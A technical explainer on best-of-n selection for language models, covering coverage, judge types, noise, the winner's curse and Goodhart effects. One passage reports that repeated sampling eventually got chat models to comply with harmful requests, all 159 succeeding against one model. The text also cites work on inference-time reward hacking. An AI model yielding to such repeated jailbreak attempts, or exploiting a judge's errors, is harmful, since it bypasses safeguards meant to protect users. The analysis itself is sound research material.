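# Best-of-n selection and the limits set by the judge

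## What best-of-n selection is and who does the judging

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from an AI model without changing the model. A user or their program samples n outputs for the same task, a judge scores each one, and the procedure returns the output with the highest score. This can help because a language model generates text by random sampling, so asking the same question four times will often produce four different answers, some better than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for it. The generator is the model that produces the outputs, and a candidate is one complete output. The judge is whatever scores, ranks or accepts the candidates, and can be a person, a program or a second model.

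*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. In one of them, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms. How much food do the dogs need for a week? Suppose a generator produces four candidate answers, and the judge gives each a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance it is correct. The paper's models gave the first three answers below. The fourth answer and all the scores are invented for this example.

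| Candidate | Working | Answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 7 = 35, 2 × 7 = 14 | 49 kg | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5 × 7 = 35, 3 × 7 = 21 | 56 kg | 0.64 |
| 3 | 15 + 6 = 21 a day, 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 kg | 0.81 |
| 4 | 15 + 6 = 21, and no step for the week | 21 kg | 0.47 |

Candidate 3 has the highest score, so the procedure returns the correct answer, 147 kilograms. A random pick from the four would be right one time in four. The selection gain is the difference between the chosen candidate and a single random one, averaged over many draws.

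The example could have gone wrong in two ways. The procedure would have returned 56 if the generator had never produced candidate 3, even with a perfect judge. It would also have returned 56 if the judge had given candidate 2 a score of 0.85, even though the correct answer was among the candidates. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) called the two requirements coverage (at least one candidate is correct) and precision (the judge can find it), and measured the gap between them. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems harder than GSM8K, a small language model of the time produced at least one correct answer among 100 candidates for 82.9% of problems, and among 10,000 candidates for 98.44%. Over the same range, the accuracy of their best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. They used only 128 problems and the judges available in 2024, so the exact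 figures matter less than the size of the gap.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents into two kinds. "Coverage-bound" failures call for a change in how the agent explores the problem, while "selection-bound" failures call for work on how it checks its results and commits to one. The paper's example is a run that ends with two proofs, one correct and one flawed. Picking at random would submit the correct proof half the time, so a judge is useful only if it does better than that.

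### The kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a person who reads the candidates and picks one. A person can compare four drafts of a letter but is too slow to read ten thousand.

A reward model stands in for the person. It is a model that learns, from people's comparisons of outputs, to predict which output they would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, gathered more than 64,000 such comparisons, and trained a model to give each summary a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

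P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people would choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. A single score, such as 2.1, is meaningful only when compared with the score of another summary of the same post.

A verifier estimates or checks whether a candidate is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by having a generator write 100 solutions to every training problem, marking each solution right or wrong by its final number alone, and training a second model to predict the mark. This method takes little effort, but they note that a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the verifier then learns from a flawed solution marked as right.

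For code and formal mathematics, ordinary software can do the judging. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat the proof checker as an oracle because any proof it accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement, though it can't catch a mistake in translating the original question into Lean. A program with a bug, by contrast, can pass all its unit tests. Of the twenty papers in their survey of verification methods, eight used a proof checker, all of them in mathematics. The other twelve used judges that can pass a wrong answer.

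The last kind of judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. It needs no training and works on almost any task, which explains its popularity, but its scores are coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual method, in which the model reads the candidates and gives each a whole-number score, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Both candidates got the same score in 27% of comparisons. The paper's own method removes most of these ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model put 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on 14, the candidate gets 14.6 instead of 15.

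Sometimes the same model generates the attempts and grades them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes this as the fallback for tasks without unit tests. The agent grades its own attempts and returns the one with the highest grade.

### Taking the highest score, or accepting and rejecting

Stroebl and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a judge. Ranking compares the candidates with each other and returns the top one. Verification checks each candidate separately against some standard and accepts or rejects it, so the procedure can stop at the first one that passes.

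The same judge can give different results in the two roles. Suppose the judge in the kennel example accepts the first candidate that scores above 0.5, and the candidates arrive in the order of the table. It rejects 49, then accepts 56 and stops before reaching the right answer, which is the next candidate.

Ranking always returns a candidate, even when all n are bad. Accepting or rejecting each candidate may return none, in which case the user can keep drawing without fixing n in advance. The two methods also differ when the judge's scores are too high. If the judge added 0.3 to every score, the ranking would not change, but all four candidates would now pass the 0.5 threshold.

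Stroebl and colleagues point out that when a judge accepts or rejects candidates, wrongly rejecting a good one usually only means drawing another. Wrongly accepting a bad one ends the search, and drawing more candidates doesn't make the judge less likely to make that mistake.

"Best-of-n selection" strictly means ranking n samples and keeping the best. "Rejection sampling" should mean accepting or rejecting each sample against a set criterion, but many papers use that term for both procedures, so it helps to check which one a paper used.

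### True quality, score and two kinds of error

True quality is how good a candidate really is. For the kennel problem, it is whether the answer is 147. For a summary, it is vaguer. Stiennon and colleagues based it on how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The score is the number the judge gives, such as the 0.64 for the wrong answer of 56 kilograms. Best-of-n selection chooses a candidate by its score, not directly by its true quality.

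Measuring true quality is expensive, so researchers often use a stand-in for it. Stroebl and colleagues used the limited unit tests of a coding benchmark as the judge, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger hidden set of tests. Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the score from one large reward model, the "gold" reward model, and trained smaller models to imitate it. They used the smaller models as judges and the gold model to measure how good their choices were.

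The gap between score and true quality is the judge's error, and it comes in two kinds.

Random error raises some scores and lowers others, regardless of what the candidate is like. When Stiennon and colleagues had different labelers compare the same two summaries, the labelers agreed 66.9% of the time, where coin flips would have agreed 50% of the time. Some of that disagreement is presumably lasting difference in taste, but a good part is random variation that depends on who happens to be judging. The simplest mathematical model, which Gao and colleagues use, treats a score as true quality plus independent noise. A reward model that always gives the same summary the same score can still have random error in this sense, if its mistakes fall on good and bad summaries alike. Scoring the summary again with the same model will not help, though using a second, different judge might.

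Systematic error pushes the scores of some recognizable type of candidate in one direction. In the same summarization experiment, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. Across all edits it did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of human evaluators preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The overall average almost completely hid the model's bias towards length.

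Once people know about a systematic error, they can sometimes cancel it. Language models that compare two candidates can favour whichever appears first, or whichever appears second. Kwok and colleagues deal with this by arranging the first round of comparisons so that every candidate appears once in each position. Nobody can do this for an unnoticed bias, and a judge in practical use may well have several.

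Both kinds of error matter here because picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those the judge overrated as well as those that are good. Random error can lead the judge to overrate any kind of candidate, while a bias towards length consistently leads it to overrate long ones.

### Where the method came from, and where people use it now

Sampling many outputs from a large language model and ranking them with a trained judge became common in 2020 and 2021. Cobbe and colleagues credit Nichols and colleagues, who in 2020 used human workers' preferences to rank a model's contributions to a shared story. That same year, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection mainly for evaluation. They picked summaries with their reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, and asked labelers to rate the ones chosen. Quality stopped improving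 sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem and returned the one their verifier scored highest. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. They considered this gain equal to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

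*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) applied best-of-n selection to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with references, using a text-based web browser. A reward model chose among 4, 16 or 64 answers. Human raters preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, raters preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors selection, since generating 64 answers takes far more computation than generating one. Nakano and colleagues also thought that selection suited browsing, because many attempts can visit many more websites and the judge has access to what each one found.

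The most visible use today is in writing software. *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* (Gülen, June 2025) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could generate several responses to one task and let the user choose. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, calls the feature "Best-of-N". OpenAI's command reference, *Command line options*, gives a range of one to four attempts, with one as the default. Four is a sensible limit when the judge is a person who has to read every version.

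Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor built around AI models, has a /best-of-n command that gives one task to several models, each working in its own copy of the code. Another agent comments on the results and the user picks a winner. This is a looser form of best-of-n because the candidates come from different models, and because the user can also ask the agent to merge parts of several versions into a new one that no judge has compared with the rest.

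In research, a candidate is now often an agent's entire attempt at a task, including every search and command. *CliffCompaction* (2026) runs coding agents several times on each task and reports the average single run, the share of tasks that at least one run solved, and the result when a trained selector has to choose. The selector uses features such as the number of steps, the length of the solution and how many lines it shares with the other attempts, none of which tests whether the code works. *TRACE* (2026) does something similar for agents that search the web. On long searches, its selector averaged 78.6% accuracy by choosing among answers the agents had already produced. That was a modest gain of 3.1 points over a majority vote among the runs, and of 1.6 points over a much larger model that read all the runs and wrote a fresh answer.

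How much a better judge could gain depends on the candidates it chooses from. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the agents on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found that a perfect judge would have solved 98.9% of the tasks. Their own judge reached 86.5%. The two figures may not come from the same set of attempts, so the difference is only a rough measure of the room for improvement. Raising n is mostly a matter of money, which leaves the question of what else limits the result.

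## How quality grows with n when the judge makes no mistakes

A perfect judge always returns the best of the n candidates, so the result depends only on the generator and on n. No real judge can do better with the same candidates. How fast this upper limit rises with n depends on the task, particularly on whether answers are simply right or wrong or vary in quality by degrees.

### Coverage on a single problem

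On a right-or-wrong task, a perfect judge succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct, so its success rate equals coverage. Let p be the chance that a single candidate is correct. The generator draws each candidate afresh from the same prompt, so the draws are independent, and the chance that all n are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Coverage is the chance that this doesn't happen:

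coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the generator has a probability p = 0.27 of solving a problem in one try, the chance that at least one candidate is correct is 27% with one candidate, 47% with two, 79% with five and 96% with ten. Each new candidate removes 27% of the remaining chance of failure, so that chance shrinks exponentially. For small p, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p candidates, which is 300 for a problem that the generator solves once in a hundred tries and 3,000 for one that it solves once in a thousand.

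### Ten thousand candidates per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of tasks: 128 word problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 130 mathematics problems written for the Lean proof checker, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, in which the generator has to fix real bugs in published software. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote 10,000 candidates for each problem in the first four sets. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of reading and editing files, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per bug, all by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

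Coverage at smaller n can be calculated from the same 10,000 candidates per problem, without new draws. If 50 of a problem's candidates are correct, a random 100 of the 10,000 have about a 40% chance of including at least one correct candidate. Averaging this chance over all the problems gives coverage at n = 100.

Coverage rose steadily with n on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, an older family trained on less code, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

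With n on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had similarly shaped coverage curves, shifted horizontally. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the number of candidates the stronger model needed to reach the same coverage.

Some of the gains on MATH probably come from lucky guesses, because a candidate counts as correct if its final answer matches, whatever the reasoning. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 candidates, and it seems unlikely to have reasoned its way to all of those answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions by the smaller Llama model and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but they didn't repeat the check on MATH.

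### Why the average rises so slowly

Coverage rose towards 100% more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the published candidates and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem on 27% of its tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

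An invented example shows how this happens. Half the problems are easy, and the generator solves them 53% of the time per attempt. The other half are hard, and it solves them 1% of the time, so the average is also 27%. With ten candidates, it solves nearly all of the easy half but only about 10% of the hard half, so average coverage is 55%. Further candidates help almost only on the hard half, and coverage is still only 82% with 100 candidates.

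Real problems vary in difficulty, and so in p, the chance that a single try solves the problem. After n tries, the generator has almost certainly solved a given problem if its p is well above 1/n, and probably has not if its p is well below 1/n. The share of problems left unsolved is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/n, so how the solved share grows with n depends on how many very hard problems the set contains.

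*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly how the share of unsolved problems after n tries depends on the distribution of p, the chance that a single try solves a given problem. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unsolved share is 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten tries. If every problem had p = 0.5, the same average, the unsolved share after ten tries would be 0.1%.

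Their general result concerns the density of problems near p = 0. If that density is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share at large n is proportional to n^(−b). This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in n divides the unsolved share by the same number, 10^b. When b is 1, ten times as many candidates leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. When b is 0.5, they leave about a third. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of hard problems. (They state both results for −ln(coverage), which is nearly the same as the unsolved share once that share is small.)

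The Llama figures on MATH fit a b of about 0.5. The unsolved share fell about elevenfold, from 17.1% with 100 candidates to 1.56% with 10,000. This estimate of b is rough, since 1.56% is only two of the 128 problems. Most of the 44 problems that the model almost never solved had at least one correct answer among the 10,000 candidates.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on the Pythia models' answers to MATH problems and on repeated attempts to get chat models to comply with 159 harmful requests. In both sets, the chance of failure on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across them followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests. This exception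 is better evidence than the good fits, because a flexible curve can fit many things, but the researchers already knew about it when they built the theory.

Forecasting coverage from a small trial is difficult for the same reason. Thirty-two candidates per problem are too few to distinguish a problem with p = 0.001 from one with p = 0.00001, but at n = 10,000 the first is almost certain to be solved and the second has about a 10% chance. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution of difficulty to the trial and calculated coverage from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the error of extending the curve. On real data the advantage is less clear. Iyengar used a similar method to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 candidates from 32, and missed by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

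Drawing from two different models helps less when they tend to fail on the same problems, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B do on MATH. Each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Iyengar calculated that mixing the two models would add 5 points if their failures were unrelated, but it added 1.6. He also found that 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 coding agents whose results he collected.

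### The expected best of n when quality comes in degrees

An essay or a summary is rarely just right or wrong, so the true quality of candidates is usually modeled as a normal distribution (a bell curve) and measured in standard deviations above the generator's average. A perfect judge always picks the best of the n candidates, so the selection gain is the expected value of the highest of n draws from this distribution.

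The best of n draws falls below a level x only if all n do. If a single draw falls below x with probability Φ(x), the best of n does so with probability Φ(x)^n. The expected best is the mean of this distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for this mean, which has no simple solution, so people evaluate it numerically or approximate it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (2024), by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, gives a good approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which holds for n from 2 to 100 million.

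| n | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | √(2 ln n) | Most often it can beat one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 99.9% |

If a generator's essays average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 8, the best of 10 should get about 72, the best of 100 about 80 and the best of 1,000 about 86. Going from one candidate to 10 gains about 12 marks, and the next 990 candidates add only about 14 more. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, the best of a million would be only 4.87 standard deviations above the mean.

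The gain slows because the tail of the bell curve is thin. The share of draws above x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The best of n draws lies near the level that only one draw in n exceeds, so e^(−x²/2) is about 1/n, which gives x ≈ √(2 ln n). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes this expression as a simple upper bound but "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples. At n = 2, it is about twice the true value in the table. It does describe the growth at large n, which is very slow. Doubling √(2 ln n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

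Answer quality may not follow a bell curve. Extra candidates stop helping sooner than the table suggests if the best possible answer is only slightly better than the average one, and they help for longer if the generator occasionally produces an exceptionally good answer.

The last column of the table doesn't depend on the bell curve. If we draw n + 1 candidates and set one aside at random, the chance that it is the best is 1/(n + 1), so the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is an upper limit, because ties lower the probability. In the WebGPT experiment, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time, while the limit was 98.5%. The reward model's errors presumably explain much of that shortfall, and disagreement among the raters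 some of the rest.

The gain also scales with the spread of the candidates. If a generator writes nearly the same essay every time, the standard deviation is small, so a gain of 2.51 standard deviations is small too. Zhang and Li (2027) found a related result on mathematics and coding tasks in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*. They measured how much accuracy 56 combinations of model, training method and task gained when a reward model chose among 64 answers. Four statistics of the answers, mostly measures of how much they varied, ranked the combinations in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90).

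### How far selection moves the output

Selection makes some outputs more likely than they are in a single draw and others less likely. KL divergence measures the size of this change. Each output has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the outputs that selection returns, measured in nats. It is 0 if selection changes nothing.

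For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that a given output outscores. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, while the best of n lands below u with probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at u by n × u^(n − 1). The average logarithm of that factor is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

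For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, so selection makes a typical returned output about 37 times as likely as it was before. The factor n × u^(n − 1) is never larger than n, so best-of-100 selection can't make any output more than 100 times as likely.

The formula doesn't depend on the judge, so a judge that preferred longer answers would move the distribution as far as a perfect one, provided there were no ties. KL divergence therefore measures how far selection moves the distribution, not whether the answers improve. This makes it useful for comparing best-of-n selection with other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

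Several earlier papers, including those by Gao and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, for which the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as with long answers. With a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the generator often gives the same answer, it was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different proof of the same bound.

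If quality follows a bell curve, no method can raise its average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, and best-of-n selection comes close to that limit. At 3.62 nats the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and the best of 100 gains 2.51. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n close to the optimum when they measured success by how often the output beats a single draw.

Drawing until a candidate passes a fixed threshold uses computing time more efficiently than best-of-n. If the threshold admits the top 1%, this takes 100 draws on average, as many as best-of-100, and the accepted candidate averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. However, this method shifts the distribution more than best-of-100 does, with a total shift of 4.61 nats.

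### The gap between coverage and the answer chosen

Coverage on MATH was so high because the researchers had the answer key. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing an answer without it, by taking a majority vote on the final answer, picking the candidate that a reward model (ArmoRM-Llama3-8B) scored highest, or taking a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods improved until around 100 candidates and then levelled off, while coverage kept rising past 95%.

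This was bound to happen with majority voting, because as n grows, the most common answer in the sample settles on the one the generator gives most often. If the right answer turns up once in 500 tries and a particular wrong one turns up 200 times, drawing ten thousand candidates only makes the wrong one more likely to win the vote. A reward model could in principle pick the rare right answer, but only if it scores that answer above every wrong one.

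In Iyengar's reanalysis, majority voting is right on about 43% of MATH problems, while coverage is 98%. A single candidate is right 27% of the time, so voting gains about 16 of the 71 available percentage points. Judges that accept or reject candidates also have an accuracy ceiling if they sometimes accept wrong answers.

Better judges have narrowed the gap in some cases since 2024. Iyengar also tested a score from Weaver, a 2025 system that combines many weak judges, on candidates from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave 86% to 93% accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 as n went from 4 to 64. On GPQA's science questions, the same method got about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from one call to a language-model judge.

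## How random error in the judge shrinks the gain

A perfect judge would gain 2.51 standard deviations of quality by choosing among 100 candidates. A real judge misjudges some of them and gains less. The simplest way to calculate the loss is to treat each score as the candidate's true quality plus random noise unrelated to that quality.

### The gain formula

Suppose that quality and noise both follow normal distributions, that quality has a standard deviation of σ, and that the noise has v times the variance of quality. Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of σ√(1 + v). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the correlation between score and true quality, which is judge accuracy r:

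r = 1/√(1 + v)

r is 0.71 when the noise variance equals the quality variance (v = 1) and 0.50 when it is three times as large (v = 3).

The judge returns the candidate with the highest of n scores. On average, that score lies above the mean by the expected best of n times the standard deviation of the scores, which is σ/r. Only part of this excess is quality. Gao and colleagues prove that the real part is quality's share of the total variance, 1/(1 + v), which equals r². Multiplying the excess by r² gives

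selection gain = r × (expected best of n) × σ

| Judge accuracy r | Gain at n = 10 | Gain at n = 100 | Gain at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.80 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |

With r = 0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.62 standard deviations of quality. Raising r to 0.65 and keeping 100 candidates reaches about the same gain. A judge with r = 0.5 needs about 570 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from 10.

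In this model, r multiplies the gain by the same factor at every n, so normal noise slows the growth but never reverses it. Even with a very poor judge, the gain keeps growing as candidates are added, as long as r is above zero.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The generator from the earlier example writes essays that average 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 8. If the judge has r = 0.5, the best-scoring of ten essays will get about 85 marks on average, but its true quality will be about 66. Only a quarter of the 25 extra marks are real, because r² is 0.25. The judge's scores for all ten essays are right on average, but the winner's score is too high because an essay is more likely to win if the judge overrated it.

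Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n selection. The same problem affects companies that test product changes on randomly chosen users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of changes selected for launch are often overestimated.

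Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average.

The winning estimate is less inflated when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is 0.54 too high. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the analyst picks the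 best option 98% of the time, and the estimate is 0.07 too high. Candidates from one generator are often close in quality, so the overestimate can be large.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In this form, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

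Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right about different parts of the problem. Bayes' rule corrects the estimate by shrinking each score towards the average. If the average is 60 and the judge has r = 0.5, an essay scored 85 gets a corrected score of 60 + 0.25 × 25, or about 66. But if every score has the same amount of noise, shrinking keeps the candidates in the same order, so the judge still picks the same essay. The correction helps us decide whether that essay is good enough to use, but it doesn't recover the lost gain.

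Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one rater gave an essay 90 marks, and four raters with independent errors gave another an average of 80. The corrected estimates are about 68 and 71, so the second essay is the better choice.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because the statistical relationship between measure and goal still holds among the highest scores. This is correct for the model above, in which a higher score always means higher expected quality. But the correlation is weaker among the top candidates. If it is 0.5 overall, it is about 0.18 among the top 1% of scores. A judge that can tell good candidates from bad ones may therefore be of little use for ranking the candidates it scores highest.

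### What averaging ratings can and can't fix

Averaging several ratings of each candidate reduces random error. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k ratings divides the noise variance by k. When the noise variance is three times the quality variance, averaging four ratings lowers that ratio from 3 to 0.75 and raises r from 0.50 to 0.76.

Raters often make the same mistakes, however. Several people may miss the same false claim or be impressed by the same confident tone. Averaging doesn't reduce the part of the noise that raters share. The variance that remains after k ratings is

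shared part + (unshared part)/k

If two thirds of the noise is shared, four ratings leave a ratio of 2 + 1/4 = 2.25, and r rises only to 0.55. No number of ratings can raise r above 0.58.

| Ratings per candidate | r, independent errors | Gain at n = 100 | r, two thirds of noise shared | Gain at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
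| 16 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.51 | 0.58 | 1.45 |

Majority votes among language-model judges have a similar limit when the judges make the same mistakes.

When ratings are expensive, it may be better to rate fewer candidates more often. Suppose there is money for 100 ratings, the errors are independent, and r is 0.5 for one rating. Rating 100 candidates once each gains 1.25 standard deviations, rating 50 twice each gains 1.42, rating 25 four times each gains 1.49, and rating 10 ten times each gains 1.35. If ratings of the same candidate share two thirds of their noise, rating 100 candidates once each is the best of these options.

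### How often people agree

Researchers usually can't measure r for human raters directly, because they would need to know the true quality. They can measure how often raters agree. The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment agreed 66.9% of the time.

In the normal model, this figure gives a rough estimate of r. If two raters' scores have correlation ρ, the raters prefer the same candidate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. An agreement rate of 66.9% gives a ρ of about 0.51. If the raters' errors are independent, ρ equals r², so r is about 0.71 for a single labeler.

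This estimate is probably too high, because shared errors also make people agree. In the example with r = 0.5, raters with independent errors would agree 58% of the time, while raters who share two thirds of their noise would agree 77% of the time. The two groups are equally accurate, but the second gains less from averaging. So the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how accurate the raters are or how much a second opinion would help.

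Comparisons with a known right answer are more informative. In the same experiment, people picked the deliberately improved version of a summary 84.1% of the time, but that may have been easier than choosing between two drafts from the same generator.

How well selection works gives a rough estimate of a reward model's r. Raters preferred WebGPT's best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. In the normal model, this implies an r of about 0.3 if the raters made no errors, and about 0.4 if they were as noisy as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers seem to have been. Either way, the reward model achieved well under half of a perfect judge's gain.

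### When the noise has a heavy tail

The gain always grows with n in the model above because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. City sizes and stock market returns are often described as heavy-tailed. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the gain can rise at first and then fall back to zero.

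Comparing an average candidate with one that is two standard deviations better shows why. To score 10, the average candidate needs an error of +10, while the better one needs only +8. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of at least +8 is about 80 million times as likely as one of at least +10, so the top scores go overwhelmingly to good candidates. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, the better candidate is only about twice as likely to reach 10. It is only 0.6% more likely to reach 1,000, so a score that high is almost no evidence of quality.

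Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a method accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold, the average quality of the accepted candidates returns to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of quality and "subexponential", and that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail than the noise. Subexponential roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Increasing n in best-of-n selection has a similar effect to raising the threshold, because the winning score keeps rising.

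Their proof asks what kind of candidate could have reached a very high score, such as 25, and divides the candidates into four groups by quality:

- Candidates of ordinary quality, say between −4 and 4, need an enormous error to reach 25. The tail of the noise is so flat that an error of 21 is not much more likely than an error of 29. This group therefore keeps nearly its usual mix of good and bad.
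- Candidates below −4 are rare and need an even larger error.
- Candidates between 4 and 21 need unusually high quality and an unusually large error at the same time, which is less likely than one enormous error.
- Candidates above 21 hardly need any luck, but they are much rarer than enormous errors because quality has the thinner tail.

Almost all the accepted candidates therefore come from the ordinary group. Kwa and colleagues widen that group slowly as the threshold rises, so that in the limit it includes nearly every candidate.

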